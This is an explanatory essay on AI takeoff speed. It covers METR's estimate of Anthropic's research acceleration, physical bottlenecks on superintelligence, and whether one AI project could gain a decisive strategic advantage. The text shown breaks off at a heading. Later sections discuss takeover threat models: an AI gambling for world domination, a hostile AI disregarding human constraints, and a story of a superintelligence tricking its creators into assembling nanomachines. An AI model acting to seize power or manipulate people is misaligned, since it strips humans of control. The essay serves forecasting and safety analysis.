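Estimates of acceleration depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but more than four times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. A single model, Mythos Preview, had a large effect on both results, because it scored about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, scored about one point above that trend.

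One unusually good model can make the trend look faster for a while. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an extra 5.8 points all at once and otherwise kept improving at 13.6 points a year. Including the jump, progress over the first six months would average 1.85 times the previous rate. The average would fall to 1.4 times over the first year and 1.2 times over the first two years.

METR found that the unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a one-time jump. These models also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model). According to thezvi, people who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

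### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The index mostly covers tasks with answers that a computer or language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's warning that progress might not be twice as fast on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. An earlier METR study, listed among the organisation's *Notes*, found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. This kind of gap between test scores and usefulness would make the estimated growth rate too high only if the gap had been widening, which could happen if Anthropic increasingly trained its models on tasks that are easy to grade.

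The earlier rate might also have been unusually low. When METR included models from every developer, it found that progress had become only 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

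According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure could also understate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. The pace at the end of the year could also have been faster than the year's average. If the pace rose steadily from its old level and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have reached about 2.8 times that level by October 2026.

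Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities because Anthropic's redactions to METR's full report of about 100 pages included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had no control over METR's conclusions. In a statement published by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement where the numbers are least certain.

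### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Training compute still contributes to progress, but it could explain the speedup only if it had grown faster than before, and METR ruled that out. Other possible causes include more staff, more compute for experiments and better ideas.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic staff disagreed in interviews about how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more now that AI could help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

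METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of it by October 2026. It called the 80 per cent estimate very uncertain. The table shows what that estimate would imply across METR's range, with the earlier pace set to 1.

| Pace now | Pace without AI's added help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
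| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the middle figure would fall from 1.6 to 1.3. These calculations exclude the help AI was already giving before October 2025, so its total contribution to research is somewhat larger.

The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic has tied some precautions to the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more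 informative.

Anthropic's next public estimate was also below a twofold speed-up. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic's public statements and METR's assessment conflict less than they seem, partly because Anthropic was describing the effect of AI in August, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. METR also counted models that Anthropic finished after the August report. If Anthropic's private estimate of almost two covered only AI's effect, it was higher than the 1.6 that METR's later figures imply.

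In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

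### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public test scores began rising faster before the change that METR measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability, then checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models changed how developers build and use AI, but that change did not require AI to do the research, so acceleration alone does not show that AI is improving itself.

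The steady rise of Epoch's public index since 2024 is consistent with METR's finding, because the index leaves out unreleased models and its top score can come from any company. One company could double its pace by catching up with rivals or moving ahead of them while the best public score kept rising at about the same rate. But if Anthropic's faster progress lasts, it should eventually appear in public scores too, unless the company doesn't release its best models.

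The flat results on OpenAI's research tasks, which Naam cites, suggest a more limited effect. They cover a different company and an earlier period than most of METR's evidence. They also measure what AI can finish alone, while Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that saves a researcher an hour on each experiment can make a company much faster even if it can't complete a long project alone.

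This kind of help may have a limit, because people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. If that doesn't happen, Anthropic's research could stop speeding up once its researchers have handed over most of their routine work.

### Whether the faster pace will continue

METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is also consistent with a ceiling on research speed. If research could never exceed four times its old speed, a company working at twice its old speed might not yet notice much effect from the limit.

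The next table compares research speed with no ceiling and with a ceiling of four times the starting speed. It uses Davidson's production function, with equal weights and a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Each year, AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 4 in the first case and by 5.8 in the second, factors chosen so that research speed doubles in the first year of both. The figures ignore the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

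| Year | No ceiling (ρ = 0) | Ceiling of 4 (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.8 |

The first year's result cannot distinguish the two cases, and the second year's might not either. If later estimates were as imprecise as METR's, a true speed of 2.9 would have an interval of about 2.3 to 4.3, which overlaps with the interval of about 3.2 to 5.9 for a true speed of 4. The two intervals would stop overlapping only in the third year.

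The pace could also double without continuing feedback. If a company gives all its researchers a good coding assistant, they may work faster from then on, but the next assistant may save much less time. Hiring can have a similar effect. To detect feedback, researchers would need to check whether each successive model raised the pace again, after allowing for growth in staff and compute.

Future estimates should therefore include unreleased models and keep the same index and baseline period, so that a change in method does not look like a change in pace. They would be more convincing if AI also began to finish longer research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic without help. If Claude led most of Anthropic's research but the pace stayed near two, something other than AI labour would probably be limiting progress. A pace of three or more in late 2027, without faster growth in staff or compute, would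 suggest that the feedback was still increasing the pace, although a ceiling of four would remain possible.

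## Whether experiments in the physical world slow a takeoff

An AI company can test a new training method on its own chips, often within days. Testing a drug or building a power station can take years, and faster thinking does not make cells divide or concrete set any sooner. Superintelligence could therefore be developed quickly but take a long time to change the world.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

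The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he predicts that not much would happen the day after people recognised an AI smarter than any human. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading existing papers, because they don't contain enough data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

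Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but he disputes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Part of that scenario has since come true, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of most proteins by computation. But computation could replace new experiments here because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

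The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the objection from laboratories to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products. In their view, AI brings benefits and risks only when someone deploys it, so its effects depend on how fast organisations change, even if AI learns to improve itself. They also think many limits on AI's power do and should lie outside the AI.

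Limits that people impose are easier to remove than limits set by nature. A government at war could drop its safety rules, but it could not speed up an experiment that depends on how fast mice age. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research.

### How much a fast mind could infer

Yudkowsky took the opposite position in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker in a code, sending one bit (a yes-or-no signal) per second. The first message ends after about 4.2 million bits, or seven weeks, and another arrives every ten years. The humans, whose average IQ in the story is 140, work out that each message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They eventually learn that the senders are slow-witted aliens in another universe, get access to the aliens'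 internet, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes the humans half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

In Yudkowsky's analogy, these humans represent a superintelligence and the aliens represent people. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

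Yudkowsky's mathematical point is sound. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, and one webcam frame contains millions of bits. People fall far short of this limit. But Yudkowsky also says that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and the apple example has this problem.

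The computational physicist titotal explains why in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Webcam footage shows them falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory that all masses attract. More footage would add little, since frame 2,001 shows almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls using a very heavy one, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's took precise astronomical measurements.

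Yudkowsky's story also assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Half a billion years in three days means thinking about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. An AI running at 100 times human speed would get only 300 days of thought in three days. Even the story's brilliant physicists need new data to correct them, and they make a major change to their theory when the third picture arrives. Most importantly, the humans need more than the star signals to build anything. They rely on reports of experiments the aliens have already done, and they use the aliens' laboratories. Yudkowsky then stipulates that the chemicals work as planned, though critics of thinkism doubt that engineering can succeed with so few trials.

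The story is more persuasive about the value of data that people already have. A real AI would start with the whole scientific literature, as titotal accepts, and that literature probably contains many discoveries that nobody has noticed. The gene-editing method CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

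### Amodei's limits on intelligence

The CRISPR example comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a particular task. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is waiting for an experiment gains little from more thought. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

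- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people all slow things down.
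- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might design a faster experiment or a better measuring instrument, or use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. The human constraints also depend on the AI's values. Amodei says that an AI with the right values would respect them, which implies that a hostile one might not. Physical limits, such as the time cells take to grow, would still apply to a hostile AI.

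Amodei guesses that AI could increase the rate of biology's most important discoveries at least tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one such discovery is made each year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together they account for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and most do not depend on one another.

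His estimate holds up even if part of biology doesn't speed up. If half of progress became ten times as fast and the other half kept its current pace, biology as a whole would advance 5.5 times as fast, and 50 years of progress would take about nine. The tenfold figure is less well supported. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity now, but in 1990 it was one of many oddities in bacteria, and researchers would have needed experiments to learn which were useful.

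### How much AI could shorten trials

Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a treatment, spending two years thinking and eight running trials. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes eight years, so it goes only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if trials take up a share *t* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the project goes 1/(*t* + (1 − *t*)/*s*) times as fast. This never exceeds 1/*t*, however large *s* becomes.

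AI could do much better by changing the trials themselves. In the next table, AI does all the thinking instantly, and the eight years consist of four two-year trials that researchers would normally run one after another.

| Change to the trials | Years of trials left | Speed of the project | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.25 times | – |
| Run two trials at a time | 4 | 2.5 times | Whether each trial needs the last one's results; patients, money and permission |
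| Skip two trials that would have failed | 4 | 2.5 times | How well AI can predict biology |
| Replace one trial with a simulation | 6 | 1.7 times | How accurate the simulation is and whether regulators accept it |
| Halve the length of each trial | 4 | 2.5 times | How soon the effects appear and how much evidence regulators require |

If AI combined these savings by ruling out two trials in advance, replacing another with a simulation and halving the length of the last, only one year of trials would remain, and the project would go ten times as fast. Amodei expects something close to this. He thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, and that researchers would need only a few attempts.

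Regulators control part of this delay. They approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. Running many trials at once is also expensive. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000, and blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. At the higher price, a trial with 3,000 patients costs $1.5 billion.

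Some of the delay would disappear if drugs worked better. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge trials to measure the benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. But a larger effect doesn't always appear sooner. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that researchers could soon compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Testing an anti-ageing drug might take decades unless researchers found an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicted how long people would live.

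A company could also run a hundred projects at once and might then get a hundred treatments, but if each needed eight years of trials, the first would still take eight years. This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would require progress at 100 times the normal rate or more. Even a vast number of parallel projects would need time for a few rounds of experiments, and one year may not be long enough.

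### Whether AI needs data from the real world

Physical delays could also slow the improvement of AI itself if AI has to learn from experience outside the computer. Narayanan, presenting *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI now has to learn by doing, citing self-driving cars. Developers need data from real roads to make the cars safer, but they can't put many cars on the roads until the cars are fairly safe, so each improvement has to wait until the previous one has been shown to be safe.

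Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the 2026 dispute. Davidson expects AI to overcome the shortage of data quickly. Developers can generate unlimited mathematics problems and keep only the answers that a computer can verify, or let AI practise in simulated environments. He also expects researchers to find methods that learn from much less data, because people already learn this way. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed. If an AI learned law, computer games and drug discovery efficiently in digital form, it might need only a little physical experience to learn physical work too.

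The fact that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teenager has already spent at least 15 years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. But an AI could also bring earlier learning to a new task, and it would have to acquire that learning only once, because developers can copy the AI.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, thinks the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because much of what experts know isn't written down and some necessary studies haven't been done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he suspects that gathering enough data to begin would take months and that the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says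 this work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it just produces "slop".

Reed's argument is stronger for some skills than for others. AI developers need TSMC's knowledge to build chips, but not to improve software on chips they already own. AI research also produces much of its own data, since every experiment leaves a digital record of what the researcher tried and whether it worked. Choosing research directions well may require longer experience, because a good choice can take months to produce results.

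If 100,000 copies of an AI each worked for an hour and pooled what they learned, they would gain about as many hours of experience as a person gets in 50 years of work. They still wouldn't know whether a decision made in that hour would turn out well ten years later. A short deployment can therefore be enough to learn skills that give quick feedback, such as programming or assembling a product, but not to learn how to run a company over decades. According to the blogger Zvi's summary of an interview with Christiano, Christiano expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. If so, people would have less time between an AI's first use in a new field and its mastery of that field.

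### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Human labour limits how fast industry can grow today, because a company can buy more machines but can't manufacture workers. Robots would remove that limit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could then grow, assuming that AI can do all human work but that technology doesn't otherwise improve. His method has three steps:

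1. He takes American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the machines and buildings that each one uses.
2. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can make for itself.
3. He calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand while producing everything it needs.

As a result, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth could be this fast mainly because an automated economy would reinvest far more of its output. Today, people consume about four-fifths of output, and extra factories would have nobody to run them. Binder calculates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

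Growth would start more slowly because few of the necessary robots and factories exist yet. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Economic growth has sped up before. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Going from 15 years to one would be a proportionally smaller change than either earlier transition. But two transitions are too few to establish a pattern, and neither depended on machines that could replace people.

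Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's output of precision gears would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids used every gear. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

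Ten million robots working 168 hours a week would do as many hours of work as 42 million people working 40 hours, or just over one per cent of the world's workforce. This estimate assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion and that the robots don't help build more robots. AI could probably speed up the expansion, but existing machines and workers would still have to build the first new factories.

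According to a note published with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. His tables show how fast industry could expand on the assumption that its owners can build whatever they want, which is often false.

### Regulation and slow sectors

Dourado made this objection in early 2023, before Binder's calculation. He argued that AI might change daily life without doing much for the economy, as he thinks computers and the internet did. American productivity has grown slowly for most of the computer age, apart from a faster period between 1995 and 2005. He explains this by looking at large industries whose main problems are political:

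- In big cities, planning rules do more than construction methods to make housing expensive.
- Energy companies face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits before they can build.
- Transport suffers from restrictive laws and high construction costs.
- Health care changes slowly, and clinical trials have become very expensive.

Dourado did expect AI to transform the media, but they make up only about 2 per cent of world output.

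One reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, is that a single industry could drive growth if it expanded fast enough. According to this reply, semiconductors could become the main source of faster growth by about 2030 if the industry grew by 100 per cent a year, or by about 2040 at 30 per cent. Because growth compounds, an industry that starts at 0.6 per cent of the economy and doubles every year adds 0.6 percentage points to growth in its first year but more than 4 in its fourth. To sustain such growth, customers would have to keep spending more on chips as chips became more plentiful.

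Slow industries can limit measured growth even if factories multiply as fast as Binder expects. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose output doubles every year, and nothing else grows. Measured output then rises by about 41 per cent a year. As those goods become cheap, people may spend a larger share of their money on housing and care. If only a tenth of spending goes on the fast-growing goods, measured output rises by about 7 per cent a year.

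Binder considers this irrelevant because he is interested in how much an economy can physically produce, including weapons. He also thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. A country that allowed robots would become far richer than one that banned them, so other countries would be under pressure to allow them too. Even if people had to do one task in 20, they could move to that task from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

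History supports Dourado, but computers never offered any country a chance to double its industry every year. Governments that tolerate planning delays when growth is 2 per cent might not tolerate them if a rival were growing by 50 per cent. But they would first have to believe that such growth was possible, and opponents could delay the first factories that might convince them. Binder's "few years" of delay would matter much more in a takeoff than in a forecast that runs to 2050.

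Some important effects of AI might never show up clearly in economic output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could eventually matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth. Several extra decades of healthy life would transform the world even if the economy kept growing at its usual rate.

### Which takeoffs the physical world would slow

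Physical limits would slow a takeoff in output the most, and a takeoff in medicine and other physical technologies the next most. They would slow progress in AI software much less, because most of the relevant experiments run on chips and take hours or weeks. Compute could still limit those experiments, and a need for real-world data could delay particular skills. Improving the chips would also depend on factories.

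Suppose AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent a year later. The first drug it designs might then need another year of trials. New robot factories could open in China within that year, but Western ones might take two years. By Binder's figures, total production would take several years to double and would start doubling every year only later. That takeoff could count as slow by Christiano's test of world output, even though AI went from human level to superintelligence in one year.

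Even if Kelly is right about the day after superintelligence arrives, people don't have much reason to relax. Zvi reports that Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Christiano's main concern is the automation of AI research, which doesn't depend on clinical trials or new factories. Physical delays would give people more time to respond only if the AI needed new medicines, machines or factories to gain power.

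## Decisive strategic advantage

Physical delays would also give the leader's rivals time to catch up. A developer whose AI became superintelligent first would still have to use it to gain power over everyone else, perhaps with another developer only months behind. Bostrom asks whether a lead of that size could let a developer dominate the world.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, so a leader that is well ahead still lacks one if others can refuse its demands. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia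 on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

A monopoly on one technology may not be enough either. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities, then building more bombs to replace the few it had while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Once both countries had large arsenals, either could have destroyed the other without being able to rule it.

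An actor can also have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others favoured launching or threatening a nuclear strike before other countries had the bomb. The American government instead proposed in 1946 that an international agency should control nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected the proposal.

Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained than a government. A government would not normally stake its whole territory on a 10 per cent chance of making it ten times as large, but an AI might have goals that made the gamble worthwhile. If an AI or a human group used its advantage to suppress all competitors, it would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government.

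### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's argument for a single winner has four steps:

1. The leading project in an important technology is usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next.
2. AI could go from human level to superintelligence in less time than that.
3. The leader would then finish its takeoff before any rival had started.
4. It could use its superintelligent AI to stop the others from catching up.

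His evidence for how long leads usually last comes from six technologies in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country was 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb and 60 on missiles with several independently targeted warheads. But it was four months behind on both satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month behind on human spaceflight. In three of the six cases, a six-month takeoff would have finished before the second country caught up. This is a small sample of government projects, and companies that hire one another's staff may have shorter leads.

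Bostrom does not expect leads to disappear, even if rivals can watch one another closely. If two projects choose different approaches and one works much better, the other may need many months to switch.

The leader could also win if its takeoff lasted longer than its head start. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12 and the rival reaches the crossover in month 15. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists climbing a hill. The gap between them widens when the one in front reaches the top and speeds up on the way down.

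This example depends on the takeoff starting slowly and speeding up later. If a hardware overhang made the early months the fastest, the rival would gain ground as the leader slowed down.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from finishing first to controlling everyone else. The leader would be the only one with superintelligence for a while, but would not necessarily be able to take control in that time. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes a similar point about the claim that the United States has to build powerful AI before China does. That claim assumes AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, which needs its own argument.

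### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

Christiano replies that faster progress makes a long lead harder to get. He argues that a 12-month lead over everyone else would then be as hard to get as a 30-year lead in aircraft is at the ordinary pace. Air forces copy one another, so no country gets 30 years ahead of all its serious rivals.

His comparison corresponds to progress at 30 times the ordinary pace. The value of a lead, measured in years of ordinary progress, is its length multiplied by the pace:

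| Lead | At the ordinary pace | At 10 times the pace | At 30 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |

If AI sped up progress tenfold, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, but only if the lead did not shrink. Rivals would also be working ten times as fast. If that let them catch up ten times as fast, the lead would fall to about 18 days, or six months of ordinary progress. If they had to catch up by hiring people, spying or building data centres, which AI might not speed up much, the lead could stay close to six months.

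If AI progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months becomes a much larger gap in ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all AI research. If the returns to research stayed at recent central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

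On these figures, suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart and never learn from each other. When the second company starts, the first company's software is about 2.6 times as efficient as its rival's. Eleven months later it is about 40 times as efficient, although the lead is still six months.

### Kokotajlo's case for domination after a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even in such a takeoff there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

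Kokotajlo's argument starts with the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later warships made those steamships obsolete. Fighter aircraft would be limited only by their ammunition in a battle against aircraft 30 years older. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other powers had not resisted. He also guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

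If technology moved 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be. He thought an AI project could gain such a lead because leaks would not speed up as much as technology did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and still needed four years to catch up. Investors would also let a leading AI company keep its best methods secret instead of selling them. DeepMind, for example, had gone years without a profit while its parent company covered its losses.

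A reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of supplies if it had fought in 1910. The reader argued that Germany lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to finish the conquest, and that the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel to keep the army's tanks moving. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry and rebuilt its supplies within a year or two, but then conceded that the reader might be right.

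The same reader cited Afghanistan, where American forces faced weapons left over from the 1980s and still lost politically. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. Both objections weaken his historical argument. His cases show that new weapons can make old ones useless, but a country that wants to rule the world also needs supply lines and people who will obey it.

Kokotajlo's arithmetic also overstated the lead. In his scenario, the leading project begins a year ahead, and leaks reduce its lead to six months. He equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to reach his threshold of 30 years.

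He also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader. He thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might dominate. This is true by his definition, but a coalition of a dozen governments would spread control much more widely than a single company.

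### The flaw Kokotajlo found

By January 2021, Kokotajlo had decided that a key part of his argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

If the leader knows 30 useful ideas that its rival does not, and the rival finds ten ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts finding 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If the leader made only a small share of all discoveries, keeping a three-year lead throughout a tenfold acceleration would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

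Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Sharing ideas adds a strong wind that pushes both cars forward. If 90 per cent of the leader's acceleration comes from the wind, the leader pulls slightly further ahead but loses most of its lead in time.

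In his model, each project finds ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. Let *s* be the share of each project's progress that comes from its own secret ideas, with the rest coming from ideas everyone can use. By the time progress is ten times as fast, a small lead in ideas has grown by a factor of 10^*s*. The lead in time is the lead in ideas divided by the pace of progress, so it has changed by a factor of 10^(*s*−1). The table applies this to a lead of six months.

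| Share of progress from secret ideas | Lead at ten times the pace | Value at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 50% | 1.9 months | 19 months |
| 10% | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| None | 18 days | 6 months |

The same head start can therefore be worth from six months to five years of ordinary progress, depending on how much the projects share. Some of this sharing can be involuntary, since rivals can learn from stolen files, departing employees and products they can test, as well as from published papers.

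How fast secrets leak matters as much as how many do. If every secret reaches the rival after four months, however fast research is moving, the leader is always four months ahead. With research at ten times the ordinary pace, that lead would amount to more than three years of ordinary progress. A reader of Kokotajlo's review argued similarly that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up along with AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

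He still defends his claims that a lead of between about four months and three years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of that length are reasonably common today. But he now thinks that the more widely a takeoff is spread, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a company that did 30 per cent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one, though he gives no calculation for that figure.

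### An edge in one ability

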